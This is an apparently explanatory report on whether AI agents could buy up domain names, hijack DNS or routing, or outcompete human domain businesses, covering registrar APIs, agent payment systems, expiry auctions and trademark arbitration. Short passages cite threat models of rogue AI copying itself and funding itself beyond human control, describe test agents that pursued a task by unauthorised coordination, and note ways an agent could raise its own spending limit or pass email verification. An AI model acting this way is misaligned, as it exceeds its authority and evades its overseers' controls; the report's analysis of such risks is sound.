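# Could AI Systems Manipulate Domain Names and Internet Infrastructure, and Outcompete the People Who Work There?

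## What is being claimed, and which parts of the internet does it concern?

A domain name is a human-readable internet address, such as example.com, that a person or organisation rents by the year. People and organisations held 411.6 million of them at the end of September 2026, 33.0 million more than a year earlier, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026* (2026). A company's website, email and staff logins usually depend on its domain name, so losing the name, or losing customers to a similar one, can be expensive.

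An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal, such as browsing, making payments, and writing and running code. Registering a domain name takes a search, a form and a payment, all of which software can handle. Some people therefore expect AI agents to register names in huge numbers, push their websites up the search results, and take business from the people and firms that now earn their income from the web. A few expect an AI system to cover its own running costs this way, with nobody in charge of it.

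This expectation runs together five claims:

1. Agents can obtain domain names, from the search to the payment to a working website, with little or no human help.
2. Agents can obtain the names that others want, ahead of the investors, firms and specialist software already competing for them.
3. Agents can win attention for their sites through search engines and through AI assistants, the chatbots and AI search features that answer from web sources or choose and buy for the user.
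4. Agents can seize infrastructure that belongs to someone else, such as a company's domain name or the route its traffic takes.
5. Agents can beat human businesses, meaning that they earn more after costs than competitors who may well be using AI too.

The first claim could be true even if the other four are false. Names in general are not scarce. There are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter names under .com alone, so an agent could register thousands of them without depriving anyone. But there are only 456,976 four-letter .com names, and investors bought those up years ago, so an agent that wants one has to buy it from its holder or wait for the holder to give it up. A new name also has no visitors until a link, an advertisement or a search engine sends some, and those visitors don't necessarily generate a profit. To support itself, an AI system would also have to earn money (the fifth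 claim) or steal what it needs (the fourth).

The size of the market does not show how far agents have come, either. The total number of registered names was 386.9 million at the end of 2025, a figure CircleID also reports, and it grew by about 25 million in the next nine months. Verisign, the company that runs .com and .net, had 183 million names in the third quarter of 2026 and a record 13.1 million new registrations. Its management pointed to AI software that helps people launch websites quickly, according to finanzen.at's *VeriSign* (2026). On that account, people are building more sites and need addresses for them, which does not show that agents are cornering the market. WhoisXML API, a firm that sells data on domain threats, counted more than 35.1 million new registrations worldwide in the same quarter and classed over 8.2 million as potentially malicious, according to CircleID's *Global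 Domain Activity Trends Seen in Q3 2026* (2026). None of these counts separates names ordered by agents from names ordered by people.

### Who makes the claims

Many of the confident claims come from firms that sell domain names or protection against names other people register. The Brand Registry Group's executive director writes in *dotBrand Domains as Trust Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that AI agents "fundamentally alter the economics of domain abuse". She argues, plausibly, that attackers can use them to generate thousands of lookalike names at once, run phishing campaigns in many languages, and probe registrars' account-recovery procedures. She recommends a dotBrand as the remedy. This is a top-level domain (the last part of a domain name), such as .fox, that a single brand owner controls.

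The group has an obvious interest in that remedy because it is a trade association for companies that have a dotBrand or intend to apply for one, according to a speaker at ICANN's *BRG Community Session* (2020). ICANN is the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system, and in 2026 it took applications for new top-level domains for the first time in 14 years, at $227,000 each. During the application period, the group's chair told members that AI was making trusted digital identity "more valuable", according to the transcript of ICANN's *RySG BRG Membership Meeting* (2026). The group may still be right, but its statement contains no figures on how many abusive names agents have registered, or at what cost, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence. The remedy also covers only part of the threat. Even TechRadar's *Why your next cybersecurity upgrade isn’t an AI agent*,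 which argues for dotBrands, acknowledges that attackers can still operate from unrelated domains.

Other sellers make similar claims with similarly little evidence. 101domain, which offers a service that blocks others from registering a brand's name, says agents can register thousands of domains simultaneously "without meaningful human involvement", but gives no example of an agent doing so. Identity Digital, which operates more than 275 top-level domains, is more optimistic. It quotes an adviser on "the rise of the one-person billion-dollar company" and reports that 40% of professionals it surveyed are betting on keyword-rich names to gain visibility in AI answers. The survey measures what people believe will work and doesn't test whether it does.

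OSIR's *What AI Agents Can Do for Domain Investors* (2026) says that a general-purpose agent will not beat professional drop-catchers, who use dedicated software to register an expired name the moment it becomes available. This claim deserves more weight because OSIR is a registrar that sells agents access to its systems, so it has an interest in saying the opposite. *AI Agents and the Unravelling of the Domain Industry*, by a co-founder of the registrar iwantmyname who no longer has ties to any registrar, argues that agents will put pressure on both registrars and domain investors, because a buyer's agent can compare prices across every marketplace and suggest alternatives. The essay is one observer's opinion, written with AI help, but more alarmed accounts tend to miss its point that the people on the other side of the deal will also have agents.

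Domain investors mostly worry that other investors who use AI will outcompete them. A contributor to *Domaining vs AI*, a thread on an investors' forum, lists bulk registration, drop-catching and smarter bidding bots among the uses of AI and agrees that those who do not adapt "will be left behind".

The claim about seizing infrastructure comes mainly from writers on AI risk. The forum post *Memetic Judo #2* says the internet is "not at all prepared against systematic hacking attempts" by a hypothetical general AI. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in his newsletter that the internet will be full of attacking and defending agents, some of them living off infrastructure and copying themselves beyond human control. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying at large scale, according to Longterm Wiki's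 summary of its analysis. These writers don't sell domain names, though Clark's company sells AI. They are mainly concerned with computing power, money and hacking, and only slightly with domain names.

### From a typed name to a loaded page

Whether any of the five claims holds depends on who controls which part of the system. For example, a bakery that wants a .com name is the registrant, the customer who will hold the name. It orders the name from a registrar, a shop that sells names, and the registrar's software passes the order to the registry, which for .com is Verisign. If nobody holds the name, the registry adds it to its master list without anyone judging whether another applicant deserves it more. The list also records the name servers, the computers that will answer lookups for the name.

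ICANN works through contracts with registrars and registries and takes no part in the order itself. These contracts cover generic top-level domains such as .com, while country domains such as .uk largely follow their own rules. ICANN also helps coordinate the numerical addresses that computers and devices use to locate one another (ICANN, 2026).

When a customer types the bakery's name into a browser, the browser looks up the matching numerical address in the DNS (Domain Name System), a distributed directory. It sends the request to a resolver, a lookup service run by the customer's internet provider or a company such as Google. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries one of the internet's root servers to find the .com servers, queries a .com server to find the bakery's name servers, and queries one of those for the address. It then stores the answer for a period specified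 in the bakery's DNS settings, so it can keep returning a false answer for hours after the correction.

Once the browser has the address, it sends its request across a chain of networks. These networks use BGP (Border Gateway Protocol) to announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. No central office approves each announcement, and routers generally follow the most specific one they receive. A network that falsely announces a small block containing the bakery's address can therefore divert the bakery's traffic, even if every DNS record is correct.

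Finally, before loading the page, the browser checks the digital certificate that the bakery's server presents. The certificate comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches that a website controls its domain name. Before issuing it, the authority typically asks the bakery to place a particular file on its site or a particular record in its DNS. The browser verifies that the certificate matches the name, has not expired, and comes from an authority that the browser's maker trusts. A valid certificate does not guarantee that a site is honest, because a phishing site can hold one for its own misleading name.

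| Part of the chain | Who controls it | Who can reverse a change |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The registrant, through its registrar account; the registry keeps the master list | The registrar or registry; a court; an arbitration panel, if a trademark owner complains |
| DNS lookup | Whoever can log in to the name's DNS settings; the resolver's operator | The registrant or its DNS provider, with a delay while old answers expire |
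| Routing | Each network, for the addresses it announces | The network that made the announcement; neighbouring networks, by filtering it out |
| Certificate | The certificate authority; browser makers, who decide which authorities to trust | The authority, by revoking it; browser makers, by withdrawing trust |

A customer who asks a search engine or an AI assistant for a bakery, instead of typing a domain name, also depends on the company that runs the service. That company decides which sites appear and can demote or remove any of them. Winning attention therefore depends on how the company judges sites, and owning more names helps only as far as the company allows.

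The parts of the chain also depend on one another. Whoever controls a company's DNS can, in many set-ups, redirect its email, obtain valid certificates in its name and intercept its password-reset messages, as Mondaq (2026) explains. One stolen registrar login may be enough to gain that control. Registries sell a defence called a registry lock, under which the registry refuses to transfer the name or change its DNS settings until it has confirmed the request with named people through a separate channel. Slow procedures also protect names, since an agent gains little from acting in seconds if the registry takes days. The iwantmyname co-founder points to the five-day wait on transfers and the 60-day locks on newly registered names, which give a human time to notice that something has gone wrong.

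The power to reverse a registration often goes unused. Interisle Consulting Group's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) reports that criminal gangs have registered hundreds of thousands of names for phishing, malware and scams, and that registrars and registries suspended only small percentages of the names on security blocklists. The reason may be partly commercial. According to Mondaq, a registration generally earns the seller the same fee whether the buyer is a brand owner, a speculator or a fraudster.

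### Who is acting, and within which rules

An agent that registers a thousand unclaimed names in an hour and offers them for resale may only be doing faster what a patient person could lawfully do in a month. An agent that registers misspellings of a bank's name to collect passwords breaks the rules, although it buys the names through the same checkout as everyone else. Stealing the bank's registrar login, or announcing a route to its addresses, is breaking in. Each calls for a different defence. Prices and purchase limits slow down bulk buyers, suspension and arbitration deal with misspelled names, and locks and stronger logins keep out intruders.

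The boundaries between these categories can shift. ICANN is starting a policy process that would stop new or untrusted accounts from registering names at scale until they have shown basic trustworthiness, so some rapid registration that is allowed today would become a violation. Murphy (2026), in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs*, thinks approval is unlikely before the end of 2027. A single scheme can also cross from one category to another. When a firm forgets to renew a name, a stranger may legitimately register it and then receive password-reset emails for every service still tied to it, but using those emails to enter the firm's accounts is a break-in.

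Who is behind the agent matters just as much. The gangs Interisle describes are people, and if they adopt AI agents they will still have human motives, bank accounts and a fear of arrest. An AI system acting for itself would obtain names or money that no person had asked it to obtain. AI companies are a third kind of actor, with lawful routes to influence that neither of the others has. OpenAI has applied for 15 top-level domains and Meta for 21, according to The Week's *How internet domain addresses are controlled*, and a successful applicant becomes the registry for its domain. These companies also run AI assistants, which influence which websites people see.

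The three have very different resources. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* describes a hypothetical AI system that escapes from the company that built it, and assumes the company would start with between 100 and a million times more resources than the system. That range is not a measurement, but it shows why an AI company's success in the domain market would be weak evidence of how well a runaway system would do.

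These actors can be hard to tell apart. An AI system cannot itself sign a registrar's contract, so the order must carry the name of a person or organisation, real or invented. John Carr, an internet safety expert cited in The Week, complains that nobody properly checks buyers' identities. Some agents also fall between the categories. *The Next Ecology*, a forum essay, recounts how agents in a cyber-security test built ways to coordinate and pressed unrelated agents into helping. A company had set the test agents a task, and they pursued it by means that nobody had authorised. Exceeding instructions in this way is serious, but it falls short of having a lasting aim of their own, such as staying in operation.

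## Can an AI agent register and run a domain name today?

Yes, an agent can find an unclaimed name, buy it in a few seconds, set up its DNS and put a working website on it. But most services that sell to agents first require a person to supply an account, a way to pay and the contact details of whoever will hold the name. A few sellers now let an agent pay without an account, though somebody still has to provide the money.

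### Buying a name in three requests

The agent places its order through an API, an interface through which software can order a service without a web page or a person. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites and is also a registrar, released an API of this kind in a trial version on 15 April 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026), a purchase takes three requests:

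1. **Search.** The agent sends a phrase such as "acme corp" and receives a list of candidate names with prices. The list comes from stored data, so a name on it may already have gone.
2. **Check.** The agent asks about the name it has picked, and Cloudflare queries the registry directly. The reply contains either the current price or the reason why the name is not for sale.
3. **Register.** The agent orders the name. The order needs to contain nothing else, because Cloudflare takes the contact details and the payment method from the account's default settings.

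Most orders go through within about ten seconds. If one takes longer, the agent receives an address where it can check its progress. Cloudflare does not refund a completed registration, so a misspelled name or a misunderstood request costs the account holder the full price.

Cloudflare instructs agents to show the user the domain name and price before ordering, but the API does not enforce this. Cloudflare leaves it to the agent's designer to make sure that a person approves each purchase.

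A person also has to do some setup before the agent can make its first request. According to its documentation, Cloudflare requires an account, an access token with permission to register names, a valid payment method, a default contact and acceptance of the registration agreement. The account owner has to enter the default contact on Cloudflare's website because there is no API for it. An agent that can operate a browser might be able to do this with the owner's login, but the owner would have to give it that access first.

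### Starting without an account

Two weeks later, on 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe removed the need for much of this preparation. Their jointly designed protocol has three parts (Cloudflare, 2026).

The first is discovery, in which the agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services, including domain registration, and chooses what it needs for the task. The user doesn't have to know which companies offer which services.

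The next step is authorisation. The user has already signed in to Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it has one, Cloudflare asks the user for permission to connect it. In both cases, the agent then gets the credentials it needs to send requests to Cloudflare.

The last part is payment. Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that Cloudflare can charge, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, Stripe also limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider.

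In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent started with no Cloudflare account and finished with an application running on a newly registered domain. A vendor's demonstration shows that this can work but gives little evidence of how often it fails. The agent also needed a person with a Stripe account, and it stops to ask for a payment method if that account has none.

Cloudflare says that a person must accept its terms of service, but Stripe's documentation describes an option that accepts providers' terms without prompting anyone. Stripe offers similar options to confirm other steps automatically, so that agents and scripts can run without interruption. A person can sign in, link the accounts, add a card and then let the agent do the rest.

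Stripe applies the spending limit to each provider separately, and its catalogue includes four companies that offer domains (Cloudflare, Spaceship, Squarespace and WordPress.com). With a limit of $100 a month at each, an agent could spend $400 a month on names. The default limit may sometimes be lower. Kernel, which supplies browsers for agents through the same system, tells its users that it is often $50.

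The user can change the limit with a single command. Agents use the same command-line tool, and Stripe's documentation describes no extra check that would stop an agent from raising its own limit, although Stripe may have one. The limit is useful protection against an agent that buys dozens of names by mistake, but it may not stop an agent that deliberately tries to get around it.

### Keeping the name

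After a domain is bought, somebody has to point the name at a server, renew it every year or so, keep the contact details up to date and sometimes move it to another registrar. Agents can handle the first of these tasks at several registrars, but support for the others is less consistent.

Cloudflare's API was still in its trial version when the company updated its documentation on 16 September 2026. It could not yet handle renewals, transfers or changes to contact details, and it covered only some of the top-level domains that Cloudflare sells. Automatic renewal is off by default, so a name that an agent buys without changing this setting will expire at the end of its term, usually a year, unless someone intervenes. According to Cloudflare's *Registrations*, the agent can switch automatic renewal on through the API, and Cloudflare then charges the account's payment method up to 30 days before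 the name expires.

GoDaddy, another registrar, released a new version of its API on 10 August 2026. An agent or any other program can use it to request a quote, which fixes the price for ten minutes and sets out the legal agreements, and then register the name with that quote. It can also create and delete DNS records. Renewals, transfers and bulk operations are due in later updates, according to GoDaddy's *Domains API v3 is now available* (2026). The company's older APIs remain in service.

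OSIR's *Domain Registrar MCP Servers in 2026, Compared* (2026) compares eight services that agents can use, most of them through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. It reports that nearly all can check whether a name is available, fewer can register one, and very few can renew or transfer one. For example, GoDaddy's MCP connection offered only search and availability checks in August, so an agent had to use the ordinary API to buy a name there. Name.com has offered registration, DNS set-up and renewals to agents since July 2025.

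OSIR claims to offer the most complete set of functions, so this comparison also serves as an advertisement. But Cloudflare and GoDaddy publish lists of their own missing functions, and those lists support its main finding. For now, many agents can buy a name more easily than they can look after it for five years. This is probably temporary, because both companies say they will add the missing functions.

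### Paying from a chat or a wallet

The main change since August is in how agents pay. On 1 October OSIR announced that an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can complete a purchase within the conversation. If the customer's balance is too low, the assistant tops it up from a card and then buys the name. The top-up requires a one-time permission for a single amount, which the customer's assistant platform or digital wallet must provide. Without that permission, the customer gets an ordinary checkout link. OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026) says the assistant always shows the cost first and buys nothing until the customer agrees.

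OSIR's arrangement is stricter than Cloudflare's. OSIR says it requires approval for every purchase, and that the agent can neither skip this step nor give the approval itself. That is the company's own account, and an agent that controlled the customer's device might still find a way to supply the approval. Even so, the comparison shows that a registrar can build the approval step into its own system.

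Other sellers advertise that no person needs to be involved. AgentDomain, which resells names through Cloudflare, gives each customer a prepaid wallet that the agent uses to buy names. The service sets the money aside when the agent places an order and takes it only if the registration succeeds. MarsH's tutorial for the service, *How to Register a Domain Name With Your AI Agent*, promises "no human in the loop". But its instructions have the agent open an account with the user's email address and billing information. Adding money to the wallet also requires completing a Stripe checkout page, which an agent could do only if it had payment details to enter.

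Some services don't require an account either. Namefi's *Pay for Domains with a Crypto Wallet* says that an agent can buy a name directly with USDC, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar. The agent pays through a protocol called x402, named after the standard web code for "payment required". When the agent requests a name, the server replies with that code and the price. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for the amount, and the agent resends its request with the signature. Namefi then verifies the signature, starts the registration and collects the money.

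InstaDomain accepts the same kind of payment and says it needs no sign-up. However, a registration needs contact details however the buyer pays. In a sample conversation on InstaDomain's page, where the buyer pays by card, the assistant collects the buyer's name, email and address. InstaDomain charges about $18 for a .com name, roughly 60% more than Cloudflare.

If these services work as described, a person no longer has to supply a registrar account or a card. An agent would still need a funded wallet and contact details. Banks usually check who their customers are, so a card payment often identifies a buyer better than anything typed into a registration form. A wallet payment may give investigators much less information.

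### Whose name is on the registration?

An agent cannot sign a registrar's contract, so the registrant is the person or organisation in the contact details, even when an agent places the order. If the order contains no contact details, Cloudflare uses the default entry in the account's address book. So if an agent misreads its instructions and registers a domain name containing a competitor's trademark, the complaint goes to the account holder, who may never have seen the order. Explaining that an agent made the mistake is unlikely to get the name back or the fee refunded.

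The agent can also put different contact details in the order. Cloudflare asks for a full legal name, postal address, phone number and email address. An agent, or the person using it, could enter a stranger's details or invent a customer.

ICANN requires registrars to check these details, but the check is weak. Under the 2013 agreement between them, a registrar has 15 days after a registration to confirm that the address, phone number and email address are in a valid format. It must also send a message to the email address or phone number and ask for a response. If none arrives, the registrar has to verify the details by hand or suspend the name.

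A successful check shows that somebody can read the messages sent to an inbox or a phone, but not that the registrant exists, because ICANN doesn't require an identity document. An agent with access to the inbox could pass the check without a human by opening the message and clicking the link. Stripe's catalogue includes email services, such as AgentMail, that an agent can set up for itself.

The timing is another weakness. A name generally works as soon as it is registered, so a fraudster may have up to 15 days to use it before the registrar has to act, which is plenty of time for a short phishing campaign.

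Stronger identity checks stop agents, including one that was running a café in Stockholm. Registrars could demand similar proof, but this would make domain names slower to register and more expensive for everyone else. Registrars have little commercial reason to do so unless ICANN or a government makes them.

### How much of this is new?

Software has registered domain names through APIs for decades. Website builders use these APIs to sell names to their customers, and drop-catchers depend on them to do business. A programmer could have written a script to buy thousands of names long before AI agents existed. An agent saves that person some time but adds little they couldn't already do.

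The bigger change is for people who could not have written the script. Cloudflare says the instruction "Register example.com" is enough, and the agent works out which requests to send. The agent can also manage the DNS settings, which put off many non-technical users. CircleID's *The Vibe-Coding Revolution* describes the difficulties, such as conflicting address records and the text records that email needs, and argues that automated tools can handle them. These users can now ask for a domain name, a website and an email address in one conversation.

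The services differ in how far they deliver this. Stripe's system runs from a command line, so it suits people who already build software or are willing to let an agent guide them through the installation. OSIR's system works inside an ordinary chat application, and the company says connecting takes a couple of minutes.

It is harder to say how reliably agents complete the whole sequence. Banna, who leads the Stripe product, writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents are now fully capable of writing code and connecting to services like Stripe's, but that setting up accounts, managing credentials and connecting services are "still too hard for agents to do on their own". Stripe sells a solution to this problem, so the statement warrants some caution, but it is still a notable admission because the company wants agents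 to do more of this work.

The new APIs matter partly because they avoid these difficulties. An agent that buys through a normal website has to find the right buttons, fill in a long form, decline the extras and perhaps pass a test designed to keep software out, and it can fail at any of these steps. With Cloudflare's API it sends three short requests in a fixed format, and with the Stripe protocol it doesn't have to create the account by hand either. A low success rate on ordinary checkout pages would therefore be weak evidence that an agent would fail with a registrar that offers an API for agents.

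Registrars still expect some errors and plan for them. Cloudflare tells agents not to resend an order just because the first reply shows it is still in progress, and to stop when a problem needs a person's attention. GoDaddy requires a unique key with each order so that a repeated request cannot produce a second registration. These precautions matter more when nobody is supervising the purchase.

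### What the money buys

An agent would have little technical difficulty buying domain names in bulk. Cloudflare allows 20 names in each availability check, so 10,000 names would take 500 checks and 10,000 orders, a modest number for software. The obstacles are the price and the limits on each account.

Cloudflare sells names at cost. The sample reply in its April announcement shows a .com name at $8.57, which was too low even then. At that price, the default limit of $100 a month would buy 11 names, and 10,000 names would cost $85,700. Verisign was charging registrars $10.26 a name at the time and was due to raise this to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, according to Domain Name Wire (2026). ICANN's fee of $0.20 brings the total to $11.17, as *com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026* (2026) calculates. A price tracker, *Cloudflare .COM Promo Codes & Domain Pricing (Nov 2026)*,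 showed Cloudflare charging this amount in mid-November.

| | At the sample price of $8.57 | At the November 2026 price of $11.17 |
|---|---|---|
| .com names for $100 a month | 11 | 8 |
| Cost of 100 names, for one year | $857 | $1,117 |
| Cost of 10,000 names, for one year | $85,700 | $111,700 |

The cost recurs every year, so a large collection is expensive to keep. Suppose an agent buys eight names a month and renews all of them, with renewals counting towards the same $100 limit. After a year it will own 96 names, and renewing them will take its whole budget from then on, so it can't add more unless somebody raises the limit.

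Raising the limit would not help for long, because Cloudflare allows each account a maximum of 100 names. Someone who wanted 10,000 names would need either 100 Cloudflare accounts, each with its own payment method on file, or registrars with higher caps. ICANN's proposed limits on bulk registration could make new accounts less useful for this.

These obstacles affect possible buyers differently. An established firm can pay $111,700 and ask a registrar for a larger account, but it could have done both without an agent. A criminal may have stolen cards and false identities, which help with both the price and the account limits. An AI system acting for itself would start with neither a bank account nor an identity, so it would have to obtain them, or a funded wallet, before being able to operate a registrar's API helped it much.

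## Could AI agents buy up the domain names that people and firms want?

AI agents probably could not buy up desirable domain names on any large scale. Most of these names already have holders, and those that become available tend to go to companies with hundreds of connections to the registry. There are too many unregistered names for anyone to hold them all, and few would ever sell. Agents may make individual investors better at choosing and selling names, but rival investors can use the same agents.

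### How a good name finds a new holder

An unclaimed .com name goes to whoever registers it first, for about $11. A name that somebody already holds can be bought through a private sale, a marketplace or an auction. If the holder stops paying, the name goes through an expiry process that lasts up to 80 days, after which drop-catchers compete to register it.

Speed helps a buyer get unclaimed names when demand appears suddenly. An agent that reads the news all day could register the obvious name for a new technology minutes after the announcement. However, anyone can do much the same with an alert and a script, and many of the best such names contain someone else's trademark, which exposes the buyer to arbitration.

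Almost every name in a new top-level domain is unclaimed at the start, but the most obvious ones would probably be gone by the time an agent could order at the standard price, because registries rarely let everyone in at once. According to *New gTLDs* (Murphy, 2026), Verisign planned to offer names under its new .web domain first to trademark owners, then to holders of the matching .com names, and then to the public, with higher prices for some names. The registry for .dot scheduled three months for trademark owners and 12 days of premium prices before opening to everyone on 2 November 2026.

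### From a missed payment to a new holder

The timetable for an expired .com name depends partly on the registrar. This is the longest version in normal use:

| Days after expiry | What happens | Who can get the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The registry renews the name automatically and charges the registrar, which has 45 days to cancel and recover the fee | The holder, by paying for the renewal |
| 1–45 | The registrar sends a last reminder and, before deleting the name, cuts off its website and email; many registrars also auction the name | The holder or, failing that, the winner of the auction |
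| 45–75 | The registrar has deleted the name, and the registry keeps it in reserve for 30 days | The holder, for a much larger fee |
| 75–80 | The registry locks the name for five days | Nobody |
| 80 | The registry releases the name | Whoever's order arrives first |

Many of the best names sell in the auctions in the second row, before the race begins. An agent can bid in these auctions, but they usually last for days, so reacting in milliseconds helps it little.

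Speed matters on the last day, when the registry accepts the first valid order for each name and rejects the rest. Only accredited registrars can send orders to the registry, and each gets the same limited number of connections. A company that wants to send more orders per second therefore collects accreditations. ICANN's fixed fee has been $4,000 a year per accreditation, so 500 would cost $2 million a year even if the company registered no names.

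Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017) measured this race in *Game of Registrars*. They found that drop-catching services controlled over 75% of accredited registrars and made more than 80% of all attempts to create a domain name, but at most 9.5% of the successful ones. Most of their attempts fail because they send so many for the same few names. About 10% of deleted .com names were re-registered on the day of deletion. Under .org, more than half of these same-day registrations happened within a 30-second span.

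Winning this race takes connections through many registrars, which a language model doesn't supply. An agent could write catching software that runs without waiting for the model's output, but it would be sending orders through one registrar's connections while its rivals used those of hundreds. It would do better to hire one of those rivals by placing a backorder, a request to catch a particular name. If several customers want the same name, the service typically auctions it among them, so the agent would again have to compete on price. This supports OSIR's view that a general-purpose agent will not beat the professionals.

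An agent might be more useful for deciding which names to order. *Panning for gold.com* (Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues, 2018) followed 28 million expiring names over nine months and found that only about 10% went to a new holder. A buyer who picked out the valuable ones more accurately would waste less money, which matters to the most active professionals, who spent over $115,000 in three months. Both studies predate today's agents, but the advantage they describe comes from owning many registrars, and better software does not remove that advantage.

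### Why nobody can corner the market

To corner the market in .com names, a buyer would have to hold so many that everyone else had to come to it. The cost depends on the length of the names:

| Letters in the name | Possible .com names | Yearly cost at $8.57 | Yearly cost at $11.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 456,976 | $3.9 million | $5.1 million |
| 5 | 11.9 million | $102 million | $133 million |
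| 6 | 309 million | $2.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 8 | 209 billion | $1.8 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

Holding every eight-letter name would cost about $1.8 trillion a year, even at the low sample price in Cloudflare's April announcement. It would also require about 500 times as many registrations as now exist across all top-level domains. The strategy would still fail, because a business that could not get the name it wanted could add a letter or choose another ending.

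Renewing all the four-letter names would cost $5.1 million a year, but a buyer would first have to acquire them, and every one already has a holder. Some holders are investors, and the buyer would have to pay whatever each of them asked. Others are companies such as Nike and Sony, which use the names for their own websites and would be unlikely to sell. Asking prices would also rise as soon as holders noticed that somebody was trying to buy the whole set.

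An agent could more realistically buy up a small group of names, such as every short phrase that describes a new kind of product. It could list thousands of these phrases and register the unclaimed ones in an afternoon. Whether that makes money depends on how many of the names sell.

### What a name has to earn

A speculator should keep a name for another year only if the chance of selling it that year, multiplied by the price after commission, exceeds the renewal fee:

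chance of sale × net price > renewal fee

If a name would sell for $1,000 net and costs $8.57 a year to renew, its chance of selling has to exceed 0.86% a year to cover the fee. At the November fee of $11.17, the chance has to exceed 1.12%. A speculator with 10,000 such names would need to sell 112 of them every year to cover the renewals.

Suppose an agent finds a name with a 2% chance each year of selling for $1,000. The name would earn $20 a year on average. If the agent could register it for the standard fee of $11.17 a year, its average profit would be $8.83 a year.

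Now suppose the name comes up at auction and ten agents make the same estimate. If there is a 2% chance each year that a sale will end the income of $8.83 a year, an investor who wants a 10% return can pay up to $8.83 ÷ (0.10 + 0.02), or about $74. Any agent that bids $50 can expect another to bid $55, and the bidding continues until the price is close to $74. The winner then earns an ordinary return on its money, and the seller collects the rest. If the estimates differ, the winner may do even worse, since the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated the name's value most.

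Competition reduces the profit from registering unclaimed names, even though they aren't auctioned. When one agent registers a promising phrase, others can register close variants. If the same number of buyers choose among twice as many suitable names, the chance of selling each one falls from 2% to 1%, and the expected revenue no longer covers the renewal fee.

An agent could keep an advantage if it had better information than its rivals. For instance, an agent owned by a marketplace could see what buyers searched for, though that advantage would come from owning the marketplace.

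### Where AI might help an investor

Profits in this business are thin enough for modest improvements to matter. An investor with 1,000 names, each with a 1% chance of selling in a year at a net price of $1,000, can expect ten sales that bring in $10,000. Renewals cost $11,170, so the investor loses $1,170 on average.

- **Better valuation** would show which names to drop. If the 300 weakest names produce only one of the ten sales, dropping them turns the loss into a profit of $1,181.
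- **Finding more buyers** could raise the chance of a sale. At 1.5%, the investor would make a profit of $3,830.
- **Better negotiation** could raise the price. An extra 20% per sale would produce a profit of $830.

These are plausible uses for a language model, which can research hundreds of companies, write to each one and answer enquiries at any hour. But the gains will shrink if everyone does the same. Companies that receive dozens of well-written sales emails a week will stop reading them, and buyers will have their own agents.

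There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI has improved investors' results. Investors and registrars describe what their tools can do, but there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of portfolios managed by agents and by people. *AI And The UDRP* (Mellet, 2026) describes an arbitration case that gives a reason to be careful with automatic valuations. The holder of onarsource.com cited a $109,000 valuation from a marketplace's AI system, which a human team had also reviewed. The panel gave the figure very little weight because nobody had explained the method in detail, and it ordered the holder to hand over the name. The name looks like that of the software company SonarSource without its first letter, so it may never have had a lawful buyer at anything like that price.

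### When the name contains a trademark

Registering a name in bad faith to profit from someone else's trademark is cybersquatting. The main remedy is the UDRP (Uniform Domain-Name Dispute Resolution Policy), an arbitration procedure that everyone who registers a generic domain name accepts in the registration agreement. To win, a trademark owner has to prove three things:

1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
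2. The registrant has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it.
3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner counts as bad faith. Holding a generic phrase for resale is usually acceptable.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which handles many of these cases, has charged $1,500 for a complaint about one to five names decided by a single panellist, and a case typically takes about two months. Mellet reports that WIPO handled a record number of cases in 2025. The previous record, set in 2023, was about 6,200 cases, whereas people and their software now register more than 35 million names in a single quarter.

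The procedure protects valuable trademarks better than it discourages mass registration. A cybersquatter pays about $11 for a name, and the trademark owner pays at least $1,500 to recover it. A registrant who loses forfeits the name but pays no damages, although United States law allows courts to award $1,000 to $100,000 per name. A firm with assets to lose therefore has good reason to make its agent check for trademarks before buying, but an anonymous buyer with a prepaid wallet risks much less.

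Panels have already decided cases involving AI. The holder of americanairlinesgroup.com claimed that ChatGPT had suggested the name for a group travel business. The panel ruled that relying on ChatGPT gave the holder no rights to the name, noted that the holder had produced neither the prompt nor the reply, and ordered a transfer. In two other cases, panels held registrants responsible for website content that GoDaddy's AI tool had generated. None of the cases that Mellet discusses involves a name that an agent bought by itself, but these rulings suggest that blaming an agent would be a poor defence.

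AI may also make it harder for investors to claim they didn't know about a trademark. In a dispute over payshap.com, the panel criticised an investor for failing to run basic internet searches or consult a tool such as ChatGPT. An agent can run those checks in seconds, so an investor who uses one to buy thousands of names will struggle to explain why the agent didn't also look for trademarks.

AI also makes it easier to write a complaint, though not necessarily a good one. A trademark owner tried to obtain upscaleavenues.com with a complaint that cited several nonexistent decisions. The panel suspected that AI had been used and found, partly for this reason, that the complainant had abused the procedure. Mellet also sees more registrants defending themselves, perhaps because AI helps them write a response.

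### Bidding for whole top-level domains

The largest purchases by AI companies are of the right to run entire top-level domains, which companies applied for in ICANN's 2026 round. ICANN published 1,615 applications on 7 October and confirmed 1,610 on 17 November, according to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026). Of these, 709 compete with at least one other application for the same or a confusingly similar ending.

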